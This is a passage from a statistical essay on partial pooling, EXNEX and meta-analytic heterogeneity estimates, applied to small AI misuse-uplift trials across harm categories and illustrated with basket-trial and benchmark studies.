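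Partial pooling can reduce error more with eighteen players than with five categories. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, a chapter from another textbook, gives a formula for the expected total error when the true values come from a normal distribution. In units of *v*, the error is *NB* + 3(1 − *B*), where *B* is the weight on each category's own result, compared with *N* for separate estimates. With five categories, it is 3 + 2*B* instead of 5. Shrinkage therefore reduces the error by at most 40%, when all the true effects are equal, and by 20% when τ² equals *v*. With 50 categories, the maximum reduction would be 94%.

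In the five-category example, the James–Stein rule puts a weight of 38% on each category's own result, which makes the cyber odds ratio 3.5. This calculation uses the average variance, 1.06, in place of the five slightly different variances. The rule in effect estimates τ from the data, and other methods of estimating τ would give different values.

The theorem weakens the objection that pooling can help only when harms are alike, but its guarantee is weaker for a safety evaluator than it seems. The guarantee covers only the total error across all categories, so the estimate for the most important category can get worse. The error measure also gives equal weight to overestimates and underestimates of the same size, which few people would accept for biological weapons.

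### Tests on language-model benchmarks

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested shrinkage on AI evaluations where they could check the estimates. They drew small samples from large question sets, estimated how accurately four small language models answered questions on each topic, and compared the estimates with the accuracy on all the available questions. They repeated this 1,000 times for each data set.

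Their method combined each topic's own average with a prediction from the other topics, using the same kind of weight as the shrinkage formula. The prediction replaced the common average μ and came from a regression on features such as the subject of the questions, the model answering and its confidence. On multiple-choice questions, the mean squared error was about 30% lower than with separate averages and 20% lower than with the regression alone. The 95% intervals were about 20% narrower than those for the separate averages, and on most data sets they contained the true value at least 90% of the time.

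With exactly ten questions per topic, the setting closest to a small uplift trial, the typical reduction in error from pooling was 19%. With 50 questions per topic, it was 14%. Pooling somewhat increased the error on one set of text-generation tasks, where the separate averages were already precise.

These results are solid because Fogliato and colleagues knew the right answers and the method usually did better than the alternatives. But their data sets had between 40 and more than 200 topics, enough to measure how much topics differ, and the topics within a data set shared a format and a scoring rule. Fogliato and colleagues also warn that someone who cares about only some of the topics should not aim for the lowest average error over all of them.

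Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) relied on similar conditions in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, a more recent study of how well a few attempts at each task can predict the results of many. This matters for misuse because an attacker who fails can usually try again. They assumed that the success probabilities of all the tasks in a benchmark come from a shared distribution, built from one or more beta distributions (flexible curves for quantities between 0 and 1). They fitted this distribution to five attempts per task and predicted results over 60 attempts, using 80 recorded attempts per task as the reference.

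The comparison method used each task's observed success rate as its estimate, without adjustment. On 3,600 graduate-level science questions, pooling cut the average error from 13.7 percentage points to 1.4. On two collections of mathematics competitions, with 30 to 53 tasks per benchmark, it cut the error from 12.9 to 4.8 points on one and from 14.8 to 6.6 on the other. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues) pools across coding tasks in much the same way and also uses the fitted model to judge when further attempts are likely to help.

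The beta mixture's advantage came from predicting results for more attempts than had been observed. When predicting no more attempts than that, direct estimates were more accurate in every comparison that Tironi and colleagues made. A small uplift trial estimates the share of people who succeed in one attempt, which it observes directly. The study's targets were also averages over a whole benchmark, so it shows that a shared distribution can describe many tasks well but provides little evidence about the error for any one task. With 30 tasks and five attempts at each, the 95% intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide.

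### Imatinib in ten kinds of sarcoma

Cancer trials are closer to the evaluator's problem because they have few categories with few people in each. One trial gave the drug imatinib to 179 patients with ten subtypes of sarcoma, a cancer of bone and soft tissue. The largest groups had 29 patients and the smallest had two. A patient counted as responding if the tumour had shrunk within two months or had not grown after four months. Overall, 28 patients (15.6%) responded, and the rates by subtype ranged from 0% to 24%.

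In *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials*, Zhou and Ji (2024) reanalysed these data with a hierarchical model for the counts. The trial had no control arm, so they measured each subtype's effect as the difference in log odds between its response rate and a reference rate of 30%. For τ they used a half-normal prior, the positive half of a normal curve centred on zero, with a scale of 3. This prior gives a 95% chance that τ is less than about twice the scale, or 6.

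The model moved every subtype's estimate toward 15.6% and gave shorter intervals than the exact intervals from separate analysis. The benefit is clearest in rhabdomyosarcoma, where neither of the two patients responded. Analyzed alone, that result is compatible with any true response rate from 0% to 84%, a range too wide to be useful to a doctor. The model can give a usable estimate because it also uses data from the other 177 patients.

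Imatinib was an easy case, though, because the response rates in the ten subtypes varied no more than they would by chance if the true rate were the same in all of them. The investigators concluded that the drug was not active in any subtype. Pooling gives sensible estimates when the categories are alike, but this trial could not show what happens when one is different.

Zhou and Ji simulated trials of four baskets, each with 20 patients. A useless drug had a response rate of 20% and an effective one 35%. They compared no borrowing, moderate borrowing (a half-normal prior with scale 3) and strong borrowing (the same prior with scale 0.3). All three methods had a 5% chance of at least one false positive when the drug worked in none of the baskets.

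| True situation | Result | No borrowing | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works in all four baskets | Chance of detecting it in a given basket | 26% | 54% | 79% |
| Drug works in three baskets | Chance of a false positive in the fourth | 1% | 9% | 34% |
| Drug works in one basket | Chance of detecting it there | 27% | 27% | 25% |

The first row is the best argument for pooling in small trials, because moderate borrowing doubled the chance of finding a real effect without adding patients. The second row shows the drawback, a higher rate of false alarms in a basket when the treatment works in the others. A developer who worries more about missing dangers than about false alarms may accept that trade-off.

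The result in the third row, which looks reassuring to an evaluator who fears that only cyber is dangerous, depends on how strictly the evaluator controls false positives. When Zhou and Ji raised the threshold to limit the chance of any false positive to about 5% in every situation they simulated, moderate borrowing reduced the chance of finding the lone effective basket from 27% to 17%.

### HiBayES and the prior on the spread

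The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built partial pooling into a software package for AI evaluations. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe hierarchical models in which attempts belong to tasks, tasks to subdomains, and subdomains to domains such as coding or reasoning. Estimates at each level draw on data from the others. Luettgau and colleagues argue that evaluators will increasingly have little data because a single attempt at an advanced task can cost hundreds of dollars, and that their method gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. According to the institute's *HiBayES* announcement, evaluators might also use the package in future to predict the results of human uplift studies from automated benchmarks.

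Some of the case for HiBayES is strong. Evaluators often report only an average, and the package adds intervals, checks on the model and a way to compare assumptions. It also handles domains of very different sizes. Luettgau and colleagues add that it needs no separate correction for multiple comparisons, because one model estimates all the effects together. This is an advantage if the model describes the categories well, since shrinkage then moderates the extreme results that a Bonferroni correction is meant to guard against.

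The evidence for the claim about small samples is weaker. The example that Luettgau and colleagues call low-data has ten attempts per task for each model, but it covers 165 tasks and four models, with 11,650 observations in all. Results from pooling across 165 tasks may not hold when pooling across only five harms.

Their rule for declaring two results equivalent is also risky in small trials. They treat two models as performing equally well if one interval lies entirely inside the other. In the five-category example with τ = 1, the interval for the radiological odds ratio (0.30 to 6.1) lies inside the chemical one (0.28 to 7.2). An evaluator following the rule would call the two effects equal, although either could be a serious hindrance or a sixfold increase in the odds.

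The most important choice for an uplift evaluator is the prior on the spread. In their first example, Luettgau and colleagues estimate the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two domains, using 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. They model the number of correct answers in each domain as binomial and draw the logit of each domain's accuracy from a shared normal distribution. The standard deviation of that distribution, which corresponds to τ, has a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1, which they call "mildly informative".

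With thousands of questions, the description is fair. The estimated accuracies are 47% in coding and 84% in reasoning, close to the raw averages. They are 1.8 apart on the logit scale, which is 18 times the scale of the prior, but their standard errors on that scale are only about 0.06 and 0.03. The domains clearly differ, and the data outweigh the prior.

With ten people in each arm, the standard error for cyber is 1.05. Results this noisy are compatible with almost any small value of τ, so the prior determines the estimate. At τ = 0.1, cyber's own result gets a weight of 0.9%, and its odds ratio falls from 9.3 to 1.9. The prior gives τ less than a 5% chance of exceeding 0.2, and even at 0.2 the odds ratio is only 2.0. Zhou and Ji used a prior with a scale three times as large to represent strong borrowing.

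Luettgau and colleagues do not propose this prior for uplift trials, and users of the package can choose another. They also recommend simulating results from the priors before looking at the data, which would expose the problem. With a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 on the spread of log odds ratios, the true odds ratios of any two categories would differ by less than a factor of 1.4 in about 95% of simulations. An evaluator who thinks a model might help hackers much more than chemists would have to reject that prior before running the trial.

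## The case for borrowing only under safeguards

An evaluator who rejects such a tight prior doesn't have to analyse each category alone. Many designers of basket trials let baskets borrow from one another by default but can exclude a basket with unusual results. They often cite the vemurafenib trial, where a drug targeting a single mutation worked in some cancers and failed in another.

### One mutation, five cancers

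Vemurafenib blocks a growth signal that a mutation called BRAF V600 keeps switched on. About half of melanoma patients with the mutation respond to the drug, so doctors had reason to hope that it would work in other cancers with the same mutation. Hyman, Puzanov and colleagues (2015), in *Vemurafenib in Multiple Nonmelanoma Cancers with BRAF V600 Mutations*, tested this in 122 patients, 95 of whom took vemurafenib alone. Five groups on vemurafenib alone were large enough to analyse:

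| Cancer | Patients assessed | Responses | Response rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung (non-small-cell) | 19 | 8 | 42% (20–67%) |
| Erdheim–Chester disease or Langerhans'-cell histiocytosis | 14 | 6 | 43% (18–71%) |
| Thyroid (anaplastic) | 7 | 2 | 29% (4–71%) |
| Bile duct | 8 | 1 | 12% (under 1–53%) |
| Colorectal | 10 | 0 | 0% (0–31%) |

Laboratory work suggested that colorectal tumours resist the drug by activating a different growth signal, EGFR. Hyman and colleagues added a second drug to block it, but only one of 26 colorectal patients responded to the combination.

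Other results confirm that the cancers differ. *BRAFV600E-mutant metastatic NSCLC*, a review of treatments, lists three more studies that gave colorectal patients a BRAF inhibitor alone, with about two responses among 48 people. *Efficacy of Vemurafenib in Patients With Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer* reports that 37% of the trial's lung group responded once it had grown to 62 patients. The original counts alone were weak evidence of a difference. A chi-squared test of whether all five groups share one response rate gives a *p*-value of about 0.09, so a difference that mattered a great deal to patients could have been mistaken for chance.

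*A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* (Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the five groups, counting every enrolled patient. The estimated colorectal response rate was 0.9% when each group was analysed separately and 9.7% under an ordinary hierarchical model. The trial treated a response rate of 15% as the mark of an inactive drug, and the hierarchical model raised the probability that the true colorectal rate exceeds this from 0.8% to 26%. It also lowered the lung estimate from 40% to 36%.

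### Letting cyber opt out

The best-known safeguard is the exchangeability–nonexchangeability model, or EXNEX. The evaluator gives each category *j* a probability *w*<sub>*j*</sub> of opting out. The true effect then comes from one of two distributions:

θ<sub>*j*</sub> ~ N(μ, τ²) with probability 1 − *w*<sub>*j*</sub> (the shared component)

θ<sub>*j*</sub> ~ N(*m*<sub>*j*</sub>, *s*<sub>*j*</sub>²) with probability *w*<sub>*j*</sub> (the opt-out component)

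The shared component is the hierarchical model described earlier. The evaluator fixes *m*<sub>*j*</sub> and *s*<sub>*j*</sub> before the trial, so the estimate for a category that opts out doesn't use the other categories' results. After the trial, Bayes' rule raises or lowers the probability of opting out according to how well each component predicted the category's result. The final estimate averages the two components' estimates, weighted by the updated probabilities.

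Suppose the biological, chemical, radiological and fraud categories are exchangeable with τ = 0.5. The evaluator gives cyber a 0.5 probability of opting out and an opt-out prior of N(0, 2²), which allows odds ratios from about 1/50 to 50.

1. At τ = 0.5, the weighted average of the other four log odds ratios is 0.25, with a variance of 0.32. Adding τ² gives the shared component's prior for the true cyber effect, which has a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.57.
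2. The observed cyber effect also varies by chance, with a variance of 1.10. The shared component therefore predicts an observed value around 0.25 with a variance of 1.67, and the opt-out component predicts one around 0 with a variance of 5.10.
3. At the actual result of 2.23, the normal curve for the shared component has a height of 0.095 and the curve for the opt-out component has a height of 0.108. Because the starting probabilities are equal, the updated probability of opting out is 0.108/(0.108 + 0.095), or 0.53.
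4. The shrinkage formula gives a log odds ratio of 0.929 under the shared component and 1.751 under the opt-out component. The weighted average is 0.532 × 1.751 + 0.468 × 0.929 = 1.366, an odds ratio of 3.9.

The trial has barely changed the probability of opting out. Other starting values show how much the answer depends on the evaluator's choice:

| Probability of opting out, before the trial | After the trial | Cyber odds ratio |
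|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 3.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.53 | 3.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.77 | 4.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.8 |

If nine of the ten assisted participants had succeeded instead of seven, the probability would have risen only from 0.50 to 0.70. With 40 people in each arm of all five trials and the same success rates, it would reach 0.82. EXNEX can identify an unusual category, but trials with ten people per arm provide little evidence for doing so.

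Complete opting out gives an odds ratio of 5.8 instead of the 9.3 from separate analysis, because the opt-out prior, N(0, 2²), pulls the estimate toward no effect. Widening the prior to N(0, 10²) to avoid this spreads the opt-out component's predictions so thinly that the updated probability of opting out falls to 0.29 and the odds ratio drops slightly, to 3.7, even though the wider prior looks more neutral.

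*Incorporating historic information to further improve power when conducting Bayesian information borrowing* (Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual choices. Statisticians typically set the probability that a basket opts out at 0.5 because they have little prior knowledge of which baskets are alike. If they guess a response rate of ρ, they give the opt-out prior a variance of 1/ρ + 1/(1 − ρ) on the log-odds scale, so that it carries roughly as much information as one patient. Some models, such as the one in *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose‐Finding Trials*, put a prior distribution on the probability itself. When the probability applies to a single category, this distribution has no effect unless its mean differs from 0.5, because the trial shows at most whether that one category opted out.

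The same problem arose when EXNEX was applied to the vemurafenib data. Each group started with a 0.50 probability of belonging to the shared component, and the updated probabilities ranged from 0.36 to 0.50. The colorectal group, where the drug had failed, had the highest probability. Its estimated response rate was 5.9%, lower than the ordinary model's 9.7% but still well above the observed zero. Borrowing was not the only cause, since a modified version of EXNEX that kept the colorectal group entirely separate still gave 6.1%, because its opt-out prior was centred on a response rate of 35%.

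### Other ways to limit borrowing

That modified version, which Daniells and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes opting out depend more directly on the results. If a basket's response rate differs from that of its nearest neighbour by more than a fixed cut-off, the basket opts out completely. For the remaining baskets, the analyst measures how much each pair of estimates overlaps, using the Hellinger distance:

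*H* = √(1 − ∫√(*f*(*x*)*g*(*x*)) d*x*)

Here *f* and *g* are the probability densities for the two baskets' response rates, each estimated from its own data. The distance is 0 if the densities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. A basket's starting probability of belonging to the shared component is the average of 1 − *H* over the other remaining baskets. With a cut-off of 10 percentage points, this rule removed the colorectal and bile duct baskets from the vemurafenib analysis and gave each of the other three baskets a starting probability of 0.74 to 0.79.

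Applying the same distance to the log odds ratios in the five-category example gives cyber a 0.61 starting probability of opting out. The trial then raises that probability to 0.64, and the odds ratio is 4.3. But this calculation uses the cyber result twice, first to choose the starting probability and then to update it, so it overstates the evidence from the trial.

Calibrated shrinkage adjusts the between-category spread, τ, for all categories at once. It addresses the difficulty of estimating τ from a small number of baskets, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing interpretability for Bayesian basket trial designs by effective sample size*. The analyst computes a chi-squared statistic *T* for differences between baskets and sets τ² = exp(*a* + *b* ln *T*). Before the trial, the analyst uses simulations to choose *a* and *b* so that τ² is about 1 when the drug works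 in every basket and about 80 when it works in only some.

In the five-basket simulations by Daniells and colleagues, *a* was −7.25 and *b* was 5.86. With these values, τ² rises from 1 to 80 as *T* rises only from 3.4 to 7.3, and a τ² of 80 amounts to separate analysis. When all five baskets have the same response rate, *T* exceeds 7.3 by chance about 12% of the time, and the method would then stop nearly all borrowing even though borrowing was justified. The method also cannot stop borrowing for one category alone, so if cyber looks different, biology and chemistry stop borrowing from each other as well.

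Clustering avoids that problem by sorting categories into groups and borrowing only within each group. As Zhou and Ji explain, a mixture model can estimate the groups from the data. In the vemurafenib trial, it would be natural to group lung cancer with Erdheim–Chester disease. Another approach, Bayesian model averaging, considers every possible division of the baskets, pools the data within each group, and weights the resulting estimates by the probability of each division given the data. Three baskets can be divided in five ways, and five baskets in 52. With only 100 participants, the data are unlikely to favour one of the 52 strongly, so the prior on the divisions strongly influences how much the estimates borrow, as the opt-out probability does in EXNEX.

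### When one basket differs

Daniells and colleagues compared these methods in simulated trials of five baskets with 13 patients each and no control arm. The response rate was 15% for an ineffective drug and 45% for an effective one. They ran 10,000 simulations of each situation and set each method's decision threshold to give a false-positive rate of 10% per basket when the drug worked in none of the baskets. The table averages their detailed results over baskets in the same position.

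| Method | Drug works in one basket: chance of detecting it | Drug works in one basket: false positives in each of the others | Drug works in four baskets: false positives in the fifth | Drug works in all five: chance of detecting it in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate analysis | 87.3% | 10.3% | 10.1% | 88.0% |
| Ordinary hierarchical model | 85.5% | 16.9% | 42.1% | 98.1% |
| Calibrated shrinkage | 81.1% | 9.7% | 16.7% | 91.3% |
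| Model averaging | 86.4% | 13.2% | 24.0% | 95.5% |
| EXNEX | 86.9% | 11.8% | 16.1% | 92.2% |
| Modified EXNEX, cut-off 1/13 | 87.8% | 11.5% | 14.9% | 91.9% |
| Modified EXNEX, cut-off 0 | 88.0% | 10.4% | 11.2% | 89.8% |

The safeguards reduce false alarms. When the drug worked in four baskets but not the fifth, the ordinary hierarchical model gave a false positive in the fifth 42% of the time, compared with 16% for EXNEX. But they also give up much of the benefit of borrowing. When the drug worked in every basket, the ordinary model improved detection by ten percentage points over separate analysis, and EXNEX improved it by four. The strictest version of modified EXNEX, which lets a basket borrow only if its observed response rate exactly matches another's, had nearly the same error rates as separate analysis and improved detection by less than two points.

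No method was much better than separate analysis at finding a single effective basket. The best result was 88.0%, against 87.3% for separate analysis, and that difference is within the variation expected from 10,000 simulations. An evaluator mainly worried that only cyber is dangerous would gain almost nothing from borrowing here, but would also lose little with EXNEX.

Uneven group sizes make the safeguards less reliable. Daniells and colleagues repeated the simulations with the vemurafenib trial's actual basket sizes, which ranged from 7 to 20 patients, but kept the thresholds they had set for baskets of 13. When the drug worked in every basket except the one with seven patients, the false positive rate in that basket was 27.6% with EXNEX, 17.9% with modified EXNEX using a cut-off of 1/13, and 8.0% with separate analysis. When the drug worked only in that basket, separate analysis detected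 the effect 68.7% of the time, the ordinary hierarchical model 63.7%, and the other methods between 68.7% and 70.2%.

Borrowing looks better over a broad mix of situations. In 20,000 further simulations, Daniells and colleagues drew each basket's true response rate at random, with the drug equally likely to be effective or ineffective. EXNEX gave the right verdict in all five baskets in 63.6% of these simulations, compared with 57.6% for separate analysis. An evaluator who expects dangerous categories to be rare should give this result less weight, because the drug was effective in half of the simulated baskets on average.

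Uplift trials also have control arms, so an analysis can borrow either the treatment effect or the average outcome in each arm. Ouma, Grayling and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Bayesian modelling strategies for borrowing of information in randomised basket trials*. Borrowing outcomes did better in small samples, while borrowing effects did better in large samples or when effects and outcomes varied noticeably between diseases. Their method extends one from *Borrowing of information across patient subgroups in a basket trial*, which simulated randomised trials with as few as ten people each, half of them on placebo. Uplift trials are small enough to favour borrowing outcomes, but there is little reason to expect novices to be equally good at fraud and virology without help, so borrowing effects is safer across different harms.

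Whatever the method, readers need to know how much an estimate depends on data from other categories. Chen and colleagues express this as an effective sample size, the number of extra patients a separate analysis would need to match the borrowed estimate's average squared error. The number is negative when borrowing adds more error through bias than it removes by reducing noise, and they suggest that analysts might then leave that category out of the hierarchical model. An effective sample size is easier to understand than a value of τ, but calculating it after a trial requires treating the observed rate as the true one, and a rate observed in ten people can be far from the true rate.

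### Borrowing within a category

An evaluator can also avoid the question of whether cyber resembles chemistry by borrowing only between tasks in the same category. In a nested model, task *t* in category *j* has its own effect, which varies around the category's effect:

*y*<sub>*jt*</sub> ~ N(θ<sub>*jt*</sub>, *v*<sub>*jt*</sub>)

θ<sub>*jt*</sub> ~ N(θ<sub>*j*</sub>, ω²)

Here ω is the spread between tasks within a category. HiBayES uses the same structure but adds a level above it that connects the categories. Removing that level and giving each θ<sub>*j*</sub> its own prior prevents results for one harm from affecting the estimate for another.

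Suppose an evaluator runs four cyber tasks, each with ten new people per arm and a variance of 1.10, and that ω is 0.5. The variance of the estimated category effect is (0.25 + 1.10)/4, which gives a standard error of 0.58. With one task, the standard error would be 1.16. The five-category example has a slightly lower figure, 1.05, because it does not include the chance that the chosen task is untypical of cyber.

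Running four tasks with 20 new participants each requires 80 people. Asking the same 20 people to do all four is cheaper, but someone who is good at one task will probably be good at the others. If people's results on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, using four tasks instead of one reduces sampling error only as much as testing 1.6 times as many people on one task. The model also needs a term for each participant, or it will treat the 20 people as 80.

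Prompts cause the same problem in automated red-teaming, where testers often write many variations on one attack. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) groups similar prompts before estimating a success rate. A language model converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm clusters prompts with similar embeddings. All prompts in a cluster share one success probability, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The overall rate is the average over clusters, so fifty rewordings of one attack count as a single attack.

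The number of clusters is unknown, so Llewellyn and colleagues give it a broad prior centred on about half the number of prompts, then weight each possible number by how probable it makes the observed successes. They tested the method on four sets of adversarial prompts and two small language models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, running every prompt 25 times. The method reduced the average error in predicting results for held-out prompts by 4% to 73%. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

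The correction can change a comparison between models. On attacks that use terminal control codes, the raw success rate was 31% against Mamba and 21% against Pythia. After clustering, the rates were 26% and 24%. With hand-labelled clusters, they were 20% and 23%, reversing the order.

For Mamba, however, the 95% interval on these attacks narrowed from 22–40% to 24–28%, even though the method had found fewer independent prompts. The narrower interval describes the average success rate over the attacks in the test set, which running each prompt 25 times measures well. It does not account for kinds of attack the testers never tried. Like other attack success rates, these figures do not measure uplift.

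Nested models can also include elicitation methods, the prompts, tools and attacks that testers use to draw out the tested model's abilities. An attacker who finds one method that works will use it, so the evaluator should estimate the effect of the best method. Shrinking that estimate toward the results of failed methods will often understate the danger.

An evaluator can also borrow from earlier trials in the same category. Daniells and colleagues (2025) do this with a power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, an old control arm with two successes in ten counts as one success in five. In their simulations, using a power prior in the opt-out component of EXNEX improved the chance of detecting an effective drug while keeping error rates similar to those of standard EXNEX. Assisted results from an older AI model should get a low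 power because they may understate what its successor can do. Control participants never used the model, so the evaluator can justify a higher power for their results if the task and recruitment have not changed.

### Adjusting for known differences

Sometimes the evaluator knows before the trial why one category might differ. A regression can use that knowledge by replacing the common average with a prediction for each category:

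θ<sub>*j*</sub> ~ N(β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>*j*</sub>, τ²)

Here *x*<sub>*j*</sub> might be the model's score on an automated test in category *j*. Each estimate moves toward the value that the score predicts, so a high score in cyber is no longer a reason to lower the cyber estimate. The categories need to be exchangeable only in the differences that the score doesn't predict, which Zhou and Ji call conditional exchangeability.

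The evaluator who knows that the developer trained the model heavily on code can set *x* to 1 for cyber and 0 for the rest. If the evaluator has no prior view of β<sub>1</sub>, only the cyber trial provides information about it, and the cyber odds ratio returns to 9.3, as in separate analysis. If the evaluator instead expects training on code to add 1 to the log odds ratio, with a standard deviation of 1, then with τ = 0.5 the estimated odds ratio is 6.2, compared with 2.5 without the adjustment.

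A simpler option is to divide the categories into groups in advance and borrow only within each group. If the evaluator groups cyber with fraud as digital harms, again with τ = 0.5, the cyber odds ratio is 4.2. But the fraud estimate rises from 1.8, when all five categories borrow from one another, to 3.0, because fraud now borrows only from cyber. An evaluator who chose the groups after seeing the results could obtain either answer, so the grouping has to be in the trial plan.

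A regression across five categories can include very few coefficients, since each one uses up some of the limited data. Fogliato and colleagues could predict accuracy from several features because they had at least 40 topics in each data set. An evaluator could get closer to that number by regressing across tasks instead of categories, using features such as how many steps or how much practical skill each task requires.

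## Can a few categories show how much they differ?

All of these methods depend on the between-category spread, τ, which evaluators rarely know. Five categories with ten people in each arm contain very little information about τ, so the amount of borrowing depends mostly on the evaluator's choice of method. Supporters of partial pooling say evaluators don't need to know τ, because the results will show how much borrowing is justified. *Systematic comparison of Bayesian basket trial designs with unequal sample sizes* (2024) gives the standard account, in which the amount of borrowing is "dynamically determined by the data", so categories borrow more when their results are similar. That description is fair when there are dozens of categories.

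### An estimate of zero

Analysts usually start with Cochran's Q, which compares the scatter of the results with the scatter expected from chance. Each result gets the weight *w*<sub>*j*</sub> = 1/*v*<sub>*j*</sub>, so precise trials count for more:

*ȳ* = Σ*w*<sub>*j*</sub>*y*<sub>*j*</sub> / Σ*w*<sub>*j*</sub>

*Q* = Σ*w*<sub>*j*</sub>(*y*<sub>*j*</sub> − *ȳ*)²

If all *k* categories have the same true effect, *Q* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, and its average value is *k* − 1.

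In the five-category example, *ȳ* is 0.63, an odds ratio of 1.9. Cyber contributes 2.34 to *Q*, the radiological trial 0.42, the chemical trial 0.32, and the other two less than 0.05 combined. The total is 3.12 on 4 degrees of freedom, which gives a *p*-value of 0.54. The five results are slightly closer together than they would be, on average, if the model helped equally in every category.

The I² statistic converts *Q* into the share of the variation between results that comes from real differences:

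*I*² = [*Q* − (*k* − 1)] / *Q*

The DerSimonian–Laird method uses the same excess to estimate τ. When the true effects vary, the average value of *Q* rises to (*k* − 1) + *C*τ², where *C* = Σ*w*<sub>*j*</sub> − Σ*w*<sub>*j*</sub>²/Σ*w*<sub>*j*</sub>. Setting the observed *Q* equal to this average and solving for τ² gives:

τ² = [*Q* − (*k* − 1)] / *C*

Here *C* is 3.82, so the estimate of τ² is (3.12 − 4)/3.82, or −0.23. A variance cannot be negative, so analysts set the estimate to zero, and they do the same with a negative I².

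With τ at zero, partial pooling becomes complete pooling. All five categories get an odds ratio of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 0.77 to 4.6, even though the cyber trial alone gave 9.3. The evaluator, who meant to let the categories differ, ends up assuming they are the same only because the trials were too small to show otherwise.

The estimate of τ is also unstable. If eight assisted participants had succeeded in the cyber trial instead of seven, it would have been 0.34, and the pooled cyber odds ratio 2.4. With nine, the estimate would have been 0.71 and the pooled odds ratio 4.0. The cyber trial's own odds ratio would then have been 36, but the *p*-value for *Q* would still have been 0.22.

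*Q* responds so weakly because extreme counts have large variances. As the assisted successes rise from seven to nine, the cyber trial's weight in *Q* falls from 0.91 to 0.58, which partly offsets the larger gap. *A new justification of the Hartung‐Knapp method for random‐effects meta‐analysis* describes the general problem that variances in small studies are imprecise estimates and may be correlated with the effects.

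Zero estimates are also common in medicine. Rhodes, Turner and Higgins (2015) got zero for more than four in ten of the thousands of meta-analyses they examined in *Predictive distributions were developed for the extent of heterogeneity in meta-analyses*. Changing the estimator helps only a little. In *Comparison of commonly used methods in random effects meta-analysis*, Tanriver-Ayder, Faes and colleagues (2021) prefer restricted maximum likelihood, which chooses the τ that makes the observed scatter most probable. This method also gives zero in the five-category example.

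### What a non-significant test leaves open

An evaluator might take the *p*-value of 0.54 as a licence to pool. To see why it isn't one, suppose the true effects do vary, with spread τ, and all the trials have the same variance *v*. von Hippel (2015), in *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses*, explains that *Q* divided by 1 + τ²/*v* then has the chi-squared distribution that *Q* itself has when nothing varies. With *v* at 1.06, the average in the five-category example, this gives:

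| True τ | Chance that the *Q* test detects a difference (5% level) | Chance that the DerSimonian–Laird estimate is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 48% |
| 1 | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 74% | 7% |

At τ = 1, some categories could easily have odds ratios ten times as large as others, and the test would miss this about 70% of the time. An estimate of zero for τ is only about twice as likely when the categories are identical as when τ is 1, so it should change the evaluator's opinion very little. The test does no better when only one category differs. If the true odds ratio were 9.3 in cyber and 1 in each of the other four, it would detect a difference about 30% of the time.

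To compensate for this weakness, analysts often use a 10% significance level for *Q*, which raises the power at τ = 1 to 41%. *Heterogeneity in Meta-Analyses of Genome-Wide Association Investigations* still describes the test as "grossly underpowered" when there are very few studies. I² has the same weakness. In von Hippel's calculations for seven studies, it averages 12% when there are no real differences and 52% when real differences account for 80% of the variation.

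An interval for τ shows the uncertainty more clearly than a test does. The Q-profile interval contains every value of τ at which the observed scatter would not be surprising. For the five categories, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 2.4, corresponding to an I² of 0 to 85%. As τ moves across this interval, the pooled cyber odds ratio goes from 1.9 to 7.3. The results therefore rule out almost none of the values an evaluator might have proposed beforehand.

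Real trials show the same thing. Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases*, analysed studies of a drug given to children after liver transplants. The interval for τ ran from 0 to 1.7 with six studies and from 0 to 5.4 with three. The wider interval covers everything from identical to unrelated effects. In their simulations of similar data, the DerSimonian–Laird estimate of τ was zero in 33% of runs with six studies and a true τ of 0.5, and in 52% of runs with three studies and a true τ of 0.75. Restricted maximum likelihood gave zero less often, in 26% and 45% of runs.

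### Hartung–Knapp intervals

One popular remedy accepts that τ is poorly estimated and widens the interval to allow for it. The ordinary 95% interval for the common average μ is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The Hartung–Knapp method replaces this with:

μ̂ ± *t* × √*q* × SE

The factor *q* is the weighted scatter of the results around μ̂, with weights 1/(*v*<sub>*j*</sub> + τ²), divided by *k* − 1. The multiplier *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. It is 2.78 for five categories, 4.30 for three and 12.7 for two.

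IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, found that the method controls false positives much better than the standard approach. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, a 2026 tutorial, recommends it as the primary method. When there are few studies, however, their results can happen to agree so closely that *q* falls below 1, which can make the interval too narrow. In the five-category example, *q* is 0.78. A common modification keeps *q* from falling below 1. The example's interval for the average odds ratio is 0.77 to 4.6 with the ordinary method, 0.61 to 5.8 with Hartung–Knapp and 0.53 to 6.7 with the modified version. Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, advise reporting conventional results alongside those from Hartung–Knapp.

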